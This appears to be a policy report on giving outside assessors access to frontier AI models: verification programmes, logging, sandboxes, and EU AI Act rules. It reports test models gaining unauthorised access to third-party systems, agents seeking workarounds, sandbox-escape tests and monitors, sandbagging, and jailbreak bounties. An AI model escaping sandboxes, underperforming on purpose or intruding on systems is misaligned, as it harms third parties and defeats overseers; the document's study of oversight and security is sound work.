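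The objection hardly applies to assessors whom the provider has already admitted and whose accounts it can recognise. To admit more people this way, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vouch for researchers. Each organisation would get traceable access to the API, decide which of its researchers could use it, and answer for any misuse. Meta has given researchers access to social media data through a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. But an organisation that answers for misuse will probably be cautious about whom it accepts, and researchers without an institution would still depend on a fast and fair appeal.

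## Safeguards that keep assessors' access from being misused

A provider that promises not to punish assessors must still keep attackers from posing as them. Honest assessors create risks too, since they can lose a password or let an agent run unchecked on somebody else's server. The most detailed public terms for managing these risks come from verified-access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic designed to relax some filters for professionals who defend computer networks or develop medicines. A group that measures how dangerous a model is fits into these programmes only awkwardly.

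### Application and identity check

Applicants for relaxed cyber filters must first prove their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a physical photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie, while organisations must supply their registration number. OpenAI combines a government ID check with signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

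These checks make it harder for a banned attacker to return under another name, and they give the provider someone to pursue after misuse. They do little to stop a genuine professional with bad intentions. OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that the company's measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It also says that they meaningfully reduce the risk of harm, which is plausible but is the company's own claim.

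Anthropic asks for proof of professional work for its Red Team tier, which covers penetration testing and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). An established testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. A university group that is good at measuring AI models may have none of this. Independent researchers can apply only for the lower Defense tier, which covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real.

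Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for the Defense tier and two weeks for the Red Team tier, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government and sets no target time for them, which could be awkward for a European assessor testing under the Code.

Researcher-access programmes require less of applicants but also offer them less. Successful applicants usually get $1,000 of free credits for standard models, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, and OpenAI offers up to $1,000 for its public models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to issue the credits, so an applicant who just misses the March review could wait until July.

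Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and cites this volume as its reason for not replying to unsuccessful applicants. It doesn't say how many applicants it admits. If 3,000 applications arrived in a month and each took 15 minutes to review, reviewing them would take about five full-time staff. A company of Anthropic's size could therefore probably give a one-line reason for each refusal. OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT to academics drew more than 13,000 first-wave applications for up to 65,000 places, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Those applicants wanted a tool for their own research, so the figure is poor evidence of demand among assessors.

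An Anthropic employee can also request an exemption from the usage policy for someone they already work closely with, and if Anthropic agrees, it labels that person's account accordingly. A personal recommendation takes little effort and probably keeps strangers out, but it favours people on good terms with the company, which makes it a bad way to find independent assessors.

### The assessor's own security

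A stolen password is more useful to an attacker when the account has weaker filters. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists credential compromise and access persistence (roughly, access that outlasts its purpose) among seven security risks of outside testing. The work draws on three workshops and engagement with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

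Anthropic's security requirements are stricter at higher tiers. Defense tier users need multi-factor authentication and must replace their API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need a login method that resists phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. The Red Team tier also requires organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks.

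Replacing keys weekly limits the damage from a stolen key but doesn't prevent it. A key stolen at a random moment works for another 3.5 days on average. At the 300,000 requests a day that a large agent test needs, a thief could send about a million requests in that time.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself, because its API console doesn't relax the filters until the workspace's settings comply. For others, such as background checks, it asks the applicant to attest that the controls exist. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, and members who don't use one revert to standard access.

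For biology, OpenAI is more concerned about people inside the customer's organisation. The terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* include channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules address the risk that a single employee with a legitimate account could extract dangerous advice without stealing anything.

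Security requirements are hardest for small groups to meet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the AI companies' industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Requiring managed devices and background checks for everyone would leave even fewer. It makes sense to reserve these requirements for versions with reduced safeguards, as the Code permits, and to let small groups use machines that a university or public institute secures for them.

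### Contract

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes the customer responsible for misuse of its access. Only the customer's staff may use it, and the customer must immediately report any suspected misuse. If someone breaches the terms while using the account and an outsider harmed by this sues OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, with no cap. This probably applies even if the credentials were stolen, because the customer is responsible for everything done with them. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to such a clause, but many universities would struggle to sign it too.

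The permitted uses also fit assessors badly. OpenAI grants access for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Measuring how well a model attacks a simulated network arguably qualifies, since OpenAI's policy allows research. But Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, at every tier. That rules out a basic safety test in which the assessor tells the model about a planned crime and checks whether it still helps. Assessors need separate written permission to run this test.

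Bug bounties often protect dangerous findings with a non-disclosure agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, participants looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme in July. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an invitation-based bounty that Anthropic has run for universal jailbreaks.

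Such an agreement keeps jailbreaks that work from spreading. But it also bars a participant who found the safeguards easy to defeat from saying so publicly, and outsiders can't learn how many people tried or succeeded unless OpenAI publishes the numbers. A signatory could hardly count a bounty on these terms as access under Measure 3.5 of the Code, which normally limits delays in publication to 30 business days.

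Government institutes negotiate their own agreements, under which AISI and CAISI tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that their findings helped it strengthen those defences. Testing successive versions lets an institute check whether a fix worked, which a participant in a one-off bounty usually can't do.

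### A separate account with some filters lifted

An admitted assessor gets an account or workspace with different settings. Keeping it separate from ordinary work limits the damage if someone steals a key and makes unusual traffic easier to spot. The table compares what five programmes change, including the one in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* and the levels that OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes for GPT-5.5.

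| Programme | Models | Filters | Who may use the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, researchers | Standard models | Unchanged | Approved researchers and their teams |
| OpenAI, researchers | Public models | Unchanged | Approved researchers |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Cyber filters relaxed by tier, others unchanged | Up to 75 people in the Red Team tier and 25 in the top tier |
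| OpenAI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.5 or, with further approval, GPT-5.5-Cyber | More precise cyber safeguards, others unchanged | Approved internal users |
| OpenAI, life sciences | A less restricted version of its services | More detail on dual-use topics, weapons help still blocked | Selected institutions with service agreements |

Lifting only the relevant filters prevents a cybersecurity researcher, or whoever steals that researcher's key, from getting help with a pathogen. However, an assessor studying both risks needs two approvals.

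A bigger problem for assessors is that the relaxed filters can still block their work. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work, and OpenAI says its programme doesn't remove all safeguards. An assessor on one of these accounts learns what a vetted professional can get from the model, which may be considerably less than the model can do. Verified access therefore can't replace access to the model version with the fewest mitigations, which Measure 3.5 provides for.

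Verified access may still matter under the Code because an assessor who tests only the ordinary ChatGPT model might be testing the wrong one. Since September 2026, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised biology model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). For biological weapons, GPT‑Rosalind could well be the "most capable" version that Measure 3.5 covers.

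### Request limits

A cap on requests stops a dishonest assessor, or someone using a stolen account, from producing attacks in bulk, and makes it harder to train a rival model on the answers. It also limits what an assessor can prove. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a $1,000 grant pays for 50,000 short questions at 2,000 tokens each, or 100 agent tasks at a million tokens each. If the model failed in none of these tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.006% for the short questions and about 3% for the agent tasks.

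Credits don't necessarily raise an assessor's rate limits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells grant holders who need higher limits to request an increase, and those on the free tier must first register a payment card. An agreed usage total for the whole test would suit assessors better than a low daily cap, because they could spend a week fixing their software and then run everything at once. The provider would know how much traffic to expect and could pause the account if it exceeded the total.

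### Logging and secret test questions

Logging causes the most direct conflict between providers and assessors. A provider needs to examine prompts to notice misuse, especially when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. An assessor needs to keep test questions out of training data and away from staff who could adjust the model or its filters to fit those questions. Research on outside access has concentrated on the provider's side of this problem, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

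#### What providers keep

Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme to let it retain their data, and by default its staff review prompts that automated systems flag. These systems flag questions about exploits, so staff are most likely to read the questions an assessor most wants to keep private. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and answers.

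OpenAI's cyber programme doesn't include zero data retention by default either, although qualifying business customers can get it separately. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to combine zero data retention with monitoring for risky activity. OpenAI said its existing systems for these customers checked each interaction individually, while the new one looks for patterns across related interactions. This could catch a harmful task split into pieces. OpenAI also said staff can't see retained content. But if the system does retain content, assessors have to rely on OpenAI's promise not to look at their questions, which is weaker protection than a promise to delete them.

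| Arrangement | Misuse the provider can detect | What each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps all prompts and staff review flags | Most kinds, including patterns over weeks | The assessor trusts staff not to misuse the questions |
| The provider checks each request and keeps nothing | Openly harmful requests | The assessor trusts that nothing stays behind |
| Automated systems check stored prompts that staff can't open | Patterns across related requests | The assessor trusts the lock on the store |
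| The assessor keeps the logs and opens them after an incident | Unusual volume at the time, the rest afterwards | The provider trusts that the logs are complete |

Anthropic plans something close to the last arrangement, with eligible organisations storing the data in cloud infrastructure they control. The provider could make such logs harder to falsify by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each request, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text. After an incident, the assessor would have to produce text that matched every fingerprint. If the assessor adds a random value to each request, the provider can't work out the text by guessing.

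#### What the Code allows

The *Code of Practice* has different rules for two kinds of testing. For the formal evaluations in Appendix 3.5, such as those done before release, signatories promise not to undermine the tests by storing or analysing inputs and outputs "without express permission from the evaluators". A provider that logs everything by default would need that permission first.

After release, Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* lets signatories use "evaluation results" only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That purpose covers watching for an assessor who is trying to build a weapon, but not searching the logs for signs that the assessor is helping a competitor. The Measure sets no time limit on storage, and it's unclear whether "results" means only scores or also the whole transcript.

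The separate ban on training without permission covers "their models", which most naturally means the models that signatories sell. It might not cover a classifier, and a provider could argue that training one on an assessor's jailbreaks mitigates systemic risk. That would often be a good use of the jailbreaks, but the classifier might block the reported prompts and miss similar ones. The assessor should therefore withhold some jailbreaks to test the new classifier. If it blocks 95% of the reported prompts but only 40% of the withheld ones, for example, the fix is too narrow.

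#### Can an assessor check that nobody trained on the questions?

Assessors can partly check whether a provider trained on their questions by withholding half of them at first. Suppose a group writes 400 questions, divides them randomly into two halves, and sends only the first half to the current model. When the provider releases its next model, the group asks it all 400. If the provider didn't train on the questions, the scores on the two halves should differ only by chance. With scores around 50%, chance would produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points only about one time in 20. A model that scored 70% on the first half and 50% on the second would almost certainly have benefited from earlier exposure to the first half.

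The check works only once for each set of questions, because the second test exposes the remaining ones. It also misses small effects, since detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 800 questions in each half. A large gap doesn't prove that the provider broke its promise, because the questions could have leaked some other way. And if a provider had its staff write hundreds of similar questions for training, scores on both halves would rise and the check would find no gap.

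No test of this kind can show whether an employee read the questions. Assessors can ask for records of who opened the logs, or for an outside auditor to inspect them, but the provider usually produces those records. So assessors can partly verify the ban on training through an ordinary API, but they have to rely almost entirely on trust that the provider follows the limits on how it may use the results.

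### Dangerous outputs and runaway agents

There seems to be no public count of assessors who deliberately misused their access. The best-documented harm in 2026 happened by accident when models without cyber safeguards acted on the real internet during tests. Good vetting may explain the absence of deliberate cases, but the accidents suggest that containing the model deserves at least as much effort as vetting assessors.

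Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models after the incidents. It has since resumed them, and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- The test runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, with the API keys stored elsewhere.
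- Beforehand, the assessor has the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to complete an impossible one.
- Each prompt states what is out of bounds as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, ends any run that leaves the permitted scope, and alerts a person.

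Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its earlier monitoring work had missed some evaluations, especially outside ones. A company has little reason to invent such failings. There is less evidence so far on how well the new practices work.

These safeguards also change what a test measures. When a monitor stops a run, as when a model refuses, the assessor can't tell whether the model would have succeeded. If 30 of 100 runs succeed and the monitor stops 15 others, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 45%. Similarly, if a model has just been told to stay off the internet, the test can show only whether it obeys, not how it would behave without the instruction. To test that, an assessor could leave the instruction out and use a simulated internet inside the sandbox, but would need the provider's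 agreement.

Dangerous text needs different handling from dangerous actions because it can be copied. Encrypting a model's answers and deleting them early stops a dangerous recipe from spreading, but also makes it harder for a second assessor to check the first one's scoring. The Frontier Model Forum notes that exact replication may be infeasible when it would reveal sensitive information or depend on infrastructure that companies can't share securely. A second expert could instead score the encrypted answers on the first assessor's machines, which would give readers an independent judgement without creating another copy of the answers.

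### Revocation

If the other safeguards fail, the provider can end the access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's cyber and biology terms are broader and let the company take any action it considers necessary to protect the safety, security and integrity "of the Services or its business". An embarrassing report could harm the business, so the clause as written would let OpenAI suspend a critic. Measure 3.5 forbids this as retaliation if the assessor has met the measure's conditions, so a signatory shouldn't reuse this wording for access under the Code.

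Assessors can also lose access by mistake. An organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier has 75 places, and every administrator takes one. If the organisation exceeds that limit, all of its workspaces lose the relaxed filters until it is back within the limit, so adding one person too many could interrupt a long test.

Setting an end date in advance avoids some of these disputes. RUSI recommends time-bound access and least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. It also warns against letting security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation. If access expires automatically, nobody can keep using a forgotten account, and the provider doesn't have to justify closing it. But the assessor can't repeat the test later, so the agreement should include a short second period for checking whether a fix worked.

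### Delivery methods that limit what leaves the provider

The delivery method determines which of these safeguards are necessary. Through an API, the assessor receives the model's answers and can save them anywhere. The provider could instead supply a locked-down laptop that connects only to the provider, which makes the answers harder to copy. It could also supply a server that holds the model itself. On the provider's premises, staff can check what assessors take away. A secure room is stricter. Visitors leave their phones and computers outside and can usually take out only notes the provider has inspected.

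| Delivery method | Tests it suits | Tests it makes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| API | Large numbers of questions, agents running in the assessor's own software | Study of the model's internals, unless the provider adds functions for it |
| Provider-supplied hardware | Tests whose answers are dangerous to copy | Tests that need the assessor's usual tools |
| Provider's premises | Fine-tuning, study of activations, interviews with staff | Long projects, and tests with questions the provider mustn't see |
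| Secure room | Reading training data, incident records or source code | Large automated tests |
| Hardware-protected computing | Fixed tests with secret questions | Open-ended exploration |

Hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing, is the most promising way to resolve the conflict over logging. The two sides first agree on the software, including the program that runs the model and the test. A special processor loads it into encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read, then signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the loaded software. The assessor checks the fingerprint before sending the key that unlocks the test questions. Only outputs agreed in advance, such as a score, leave the machine.

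If the assessor can inspect the software, it can confirm that the software doesn't save the test questions, instead of relying on the provider's word. The provider can include a misuse monitor that raises an alarm without revealing the rest of the test. The provider may not want to show anyone the program that runs its model, but an auditor both sides trust could inspect it for them.

Researchers with physical access to such processors have broken their protection, and a provider has physical access to its own machines. A neutral data centre would reduce that risk, but the provider would have to send its weights there. The method also suits some tests much better than others. An assessor who sees only a score can't tell whether the model misunderstood a question or found a way to cheat, so the agreed outputs should include at least a sample of full answers.

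## Whether required access conflicts with a provider's security

Companies often object that a duty to admit outside assessors would make their models less secure. Security was part of Microsoft's objection to "non-restrictive access" in 2025. Industry associations developed the argument in April 2026, when the European Commission consulted on a draft regulation about its own evaluations of AI models. It has four premises:

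1. Outside access adds routes by which an attacker could reach a model.
2. What the attacker could get is dangerous or valuable.
3. Safeguards can't reduce the added risk enough.
4. A duty takes away the provider's power to refuse.

If all four claims are true, a provider can't both grant the access and keep its model secure. If safeguards work well enough, the duty to grant access requires money and effort from the provider but reduces security only slightly.

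### What an attacker could get

Theft of the weights would be the worst loss, because a thief could run the model without filters, train away its refusals and keep it forever. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, cites a RAND report that lists 38 ways to steal a developer's weights.

An API doesn't give users a model's weights, and the size of a large model makes it hard to smuggle them out through the API. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes, and an attacker who has broken into the provider's servers tries to hide them in the answers sent to an assessor's account. At 300,000 answers a day of 4,000 characters each, the account receives 1.2 gigabytes a day. Even if the answers contained nothing but weights, a 20-day test would carry only 2.4% of the model. A provider can therefore allow enough traffic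 for a large test and still cap the output far below what the attacker would need.

Activations take up much more space. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer produces about 2 megabytes of them for every token, so an assessor should analyse them on the provider's computers instead of downloading them in bulk.

Until the provider closes a stolen assessor account, the thief has whatever settings the assessor had, perhaps including an exemption from automatic bans. The thief also gets free computing. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 300,000 requests a day of 5,000 tokens each are worth $15,000 a day.

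A rival could also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the original model's answers. Ordinary customers can already try this, so an assessor with the same access adds little risk. The raw chain of thought is more useful to a rival because it shows how the model reached its answers, and a test with 6 million requests could produce a large training set of this reasoning. The provider could reduce this risk by letting assessors search the reasoning on the provider's own system and export only the excerpts they need.

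Assessors may also learn trade secrets, such as what was in the training data or how a classifier works. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the response of another technology industry association, warns that an expert who evaluates several competing providers might leak one company's secrets to another. The expert might also give them all the same advice, which could leave them with the same weaknesses. A leaked secret mostly harms the company, unless it helps people get past the company's safeguards.

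Finally, a dangerous answer could leak. A cap on requests or a quick suspension helps against an attacker who wants to hack thousands of companies, because that takes a lot of requests. But an attacker who wants instructions for a pathogen might get them in a few answers, before either measure takes effect.

### How the argument fares for three kinds of access

| Premise | Public version through an API | Helpful-only version through an API | Copy of the weights |
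|---|---|---|---|
| Access adds a route of attack | Barely, since anyone can open an account | Yes, since customers can't reach this version | Yes, through any weakness in the assessor's network |
| What could leak is dangerous or valuable | Mainly the chain of thought, if assessors get it | Yes, dangerous answers | Yes, the whole model |
| Safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | False | Probably false for hacking, less clear for biology | Plausible |
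| The provider loses its power to refuse | Partly, but it already serves strangers | Partly, since it can reject applicants but not all of them | Not under the Code, but the Commission can demand access |

The security argument against required access is very weak for the public version of a model. A provider that sells its model to anyone with a payment card can't plausibly claim that a university group with the same access endangers its security. If the group's account is exempt from automatic bans, the provider can watch that account more closely.

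Giving assessors a helpful-only version does add routes by which an attacker could reach a dangerous model, so the security risk depends on the safeguards. Separate accounts, short-lived keys and live monitoring should make a stolen account much less useful for hacking. For biology, the provider may reasonably want assessors to work on its premises, where it can control what material they take away. An assessor could still memorise a crucial step, but so could the provider's own testers, and the provider evidently accepts that risk.

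BSA concedes that the AI Office could fully achieve its objectives through API access with audit trails, joint testing protocols or secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the model. BSA was discussing a regulator's evaluations and did not specifically address independent assessors or helpful-only versions. A regulator's experts may also be fewer than independent assessors and have stricter legal duties. Still, if these methods can protect a model from misuse by outside experts, a provider needs to explain why they would fail with assessors it has vetted itself.

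The argument is strongest against giving assessors a copy of the weights. The assessor's network would then have to be as secure as the provider's, and the provider could not revoke the copy after a theft. BSA adds that regulators expect developers to keep strict custody of weights, and that a European demand for them would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or hostile intentions. The concern about precedent seems reasonable, although a hostile government might demand the weights anyway.

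But the Code doesn't require providers to hand over weights, as BSA points out. BSA says the Commission should follow Measure 3.5 because it permits access through an API, on the premises or on secure hardware. BSA makes the industry's most forceful security argument, yet it treats the Code's access duty as the safer alternative.

Uuk (2026), who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, takes the opposing view in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Uuk argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for finding risks that API tests miss. In the main example, METR called its own evaluation of OpenAI's o3 "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk concludes that METR would have needed access to the model's internal reasoning. That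 is a good reason to let assessors read the chain of thought and study activations, but they can do both without possessing the weights.

### Breaches through contractors and assessors

There seems to be no public record of an attacker stealing a leading provider's weights through an independent assessor. That is weak evidence of safety, because few assessors have had deep access and a company might not notice or disclose a theft.

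The best-known recent breach involved a contractor. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments". At the time, Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 companies, so they could improve their security before a wider release.

The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that a handful of people in a private online chat got access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration corroborated the account, and that the group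 had kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (eWeek, 2026) also describes access through a contractor-linked system. These reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights.

The incident supports the premise that third parties add routes of attack, but it doesn't show that assessors are riskier than the suppliers and customers a provider already deals with. Providers also leak information without outside help. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Fortune first learned of Mythos because a security lapse had exposed details of it in a publicly accessible database.

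Assessors add proportionally more risk when fewer other people have access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies had probably been able to use Mythos. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model, and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per year of leaking access to it. Adding 50 assessors raises the chance of at least one leak in a year from about 18.1% to 18.5%. If only 100 employees could use a helpful-only version, adding the same 50 assessors would raise the chance from about 1% to 1.5%. The increase is similar in percentage points, but in the second case it is about half the original risk. This is a good reason to admit fewer people to the helpful-only version and to protect it better.

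Assessors have caused a different kind of security failure, in which a model under test attacked a third party. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* summarises Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six ran in an environment operated by Irregular, the outside testing company that had a similar accident in its work for OpenAI.

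These cases are serious and give some support to CCIA Europe's worry about experts who serve several providers, since one assessor's mistake can affect several companies' tests. But the failure exposed other organisations, not Anthropic's weights. Similar failures can also happen inside a provider, as when OpenAI's own systems attacked Hugging Face in July. Better containment would help with both outside and in-house testing, whereas keeping assessors out would leave the provider's own tests just as dangerous.

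### The Code's security duties

Commitment 6 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Access that a provider has granted to an assessor isn't unauthorised, so a signatory can comply with both this commitment and Measure 3.5, though in practice meeting one can make it harder to meet the other.

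#### Attackers and insiders

Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it defends against. These include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code assumes that such a group starts with no access to the company. A group that has stolen an assessor's password has an advantage that this definition leaves out, so a signatory that admits assessors should plan for a stronger attacker.

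The goal must also cover insider threats, meaning hostile acts by people or AI models "with access to sensitive organisational resources", as well as accidental leaks. The Code's examples include managers, researchers and industrial spies. A dishonest assessor who works on the premises or reads confidential documents would probably count too.

Appendix 4 of the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them. An assessor who only sends prompts has no such access, so the checks shouldn't apply. For the formal evaluations in Appendix 3.5, the Code gives outsiders access "without prejudice to" this requirement, so the security rule stays in force where the two overlap. However, a provider could use background checks to exclude critics, unless it publishes what would disqualify someone.

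#### Few people or an adequate number

The Code requires signatories to give access to unreleased weights only to the software and people that need it, to review these permissions at least every six months, and to limit how many people can reach the weights through less protected interfaces. Measure 3.5 calls for an "adequate number" of assessors. The security duties barely conflict with this measure as long as assessors only send prompts. They conflict more when an assessor needs activations or gradients, because the testing software then has to read these values directly from the running model.

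For formal evaluations, Appendix 3.4 of the Code directs signatories to consider the security risks of deeper access and take appropriate measures. It treats the risk mainly as a reason for safeguards, although a provider might still argue that no safeguard makes a particular kind of access "adequate".

The final Code lets the number of assessors, the selection criteria and the security measures differ between the public version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest mitigations. A provider could require only a secure login for the public version, have assessors read the chain of thought on its own system, and admit a few teams to its premises to test the version with the fewest mitigations. This flexibility resolves most of the conflict between access and security, but a provider could also set criteria and security measures that only large firms or its existing partners can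 meet. An assessor would then have to argue that the number admitted was inadequate.

#### Versions that might otherwise disappear

A signatory's security duties for a model last until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Deleting a helpful-only version after internal tests is therefore the surest way to protect it. Measure 3.5 requires access to such a version only "if it exists", so after deleting it, the provider would also no longer have to give assessors access to it.

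A provider could delete the helpful-only version for good security reasons or because it has something to hide. The AI Office could reasonably ask a signatory to keep that version for as long as it sells the model, since the provider must secure the public version's weights for that long anyway.

### Does outside testing improve security?

Supporters of access reply that outsiders make providers safer by finding flaws. The Code partly reflects this view. Its security appendix includes regular outside security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate, as well as frequent attacks by test teams, bug bounties and secure channels for outsiders to report problems. But these measures test the company's networks and staff, whereas an assessor under Measure 3.5 tests the model and is unlikely to notice that intruders could enter the data centre.

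The evidence that assessors' access can improve security is strongest for a model's filters. Anthropic credits government testers with helping it strengthen the classifiers it uses as filters, and it would have had little reason to credit them if their findings were useless. A better filter protects the public from misuse and also limits what someone can do with a stolen customer account.

Finding a flaw improves security only if the provider fixes it. The Belfer Center's researchers found specific public responses to only 25 of 179 serious findings. A provider that ignores a report is no safer, and one more person knows how to defeat its safeguards.

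Giving outsiders access to a model can also improve security elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Defenders can clearly benefit from access to a powerful model, but Mozilla was using it to repair its own software rather than to assess Anthropic's.

Disclosure may matter as much as access, because a company that discloses a failure gives others more reason to look for their own. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found incidents in its own testing programme.

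Nobody seems to have compared the breaches that assessors prevent with those they cause. There is good evidence that outside testing strengthens refusals and filters, but hardly any on whether it helps or hinders the protection of model weights from theft. A security review by specialists would probably do more to prevent theft than a test of the model.

### What the Commission can demand

The Code requires less access than the Commission can demand under the AI Act. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

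The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access may include source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the provider's employees have. Providers must make sure that no constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This is the closest binding EU law comes to non-restrictive access, but it covers only the Commission and its experts.

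BSA asked the Commission to remove the references to weights and employee-level access. It also asked that evaluators be allowed to inspect the model's state but not modify it, because it feared they might alter a model in use. The Commission kept all three powers. Apollo Research's experiment on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning, shows why an evaluator might need to modify a model's state. The evaluator can address BSA's concern by modifying a separate copy that no customer uses.

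#### Limits on the demand

The final regulation requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Article 78 of the Act adds stricter limits. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They must also respect trade secrets.

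The Commission therefore has to justify each type of access it chooses from the list. If it wants to know whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, a helpful-only version behind an API should be enough, and it would struggle to defend a demand for the weights. It has a better case for studying the model's internals if it suspects a hidden trigger, though it could usually do that on the provider's computers.

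The regulation also applies Article 78's duties to appointed experts and binds them to professional secrecy under the EU treaties. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. CCIA Europe had wanted the regulation to make verified security a strict condition of appointment and give providers a formal right to object to an expert. Under the final text, providers can submit reasoned observations but can't veto anyone. The Commission must also consider an expert's previous evaluations and recent contracts with providers, but an expert may evaluate several competitors.

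It is less clear whether Article 78 covers an assessor whom a provider admits under Measure 3.5. The article applies to anyone "involved in the application of" the Act. The provider could argue that this includes the assessor, because the code helps providers comply with the Act, but the code is voluntary and the assessor does not act for an authority. A provider that wants to protect its secrets should therefore put specific confidentiality terms in the access agreement.

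#### Switching off the logs

The sharpest conflict in the consultation was over logs. The draft let the Commission require a provider to disable and remove any logging that could record the Commission's access. CCIA Europe argued that this would conflict with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. BSA objected that without logs a provider couldn't verify that evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. AAE (2026), the European association of actuaries, which has less at stake than the AI companies, also pointed out that inspectors usually treat an audit trail as a key safeguard, and that without one it may be harder to prove which steps an evaluation included.

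Uuk defended the power because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. The final regulation keeps the power but allows its use only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

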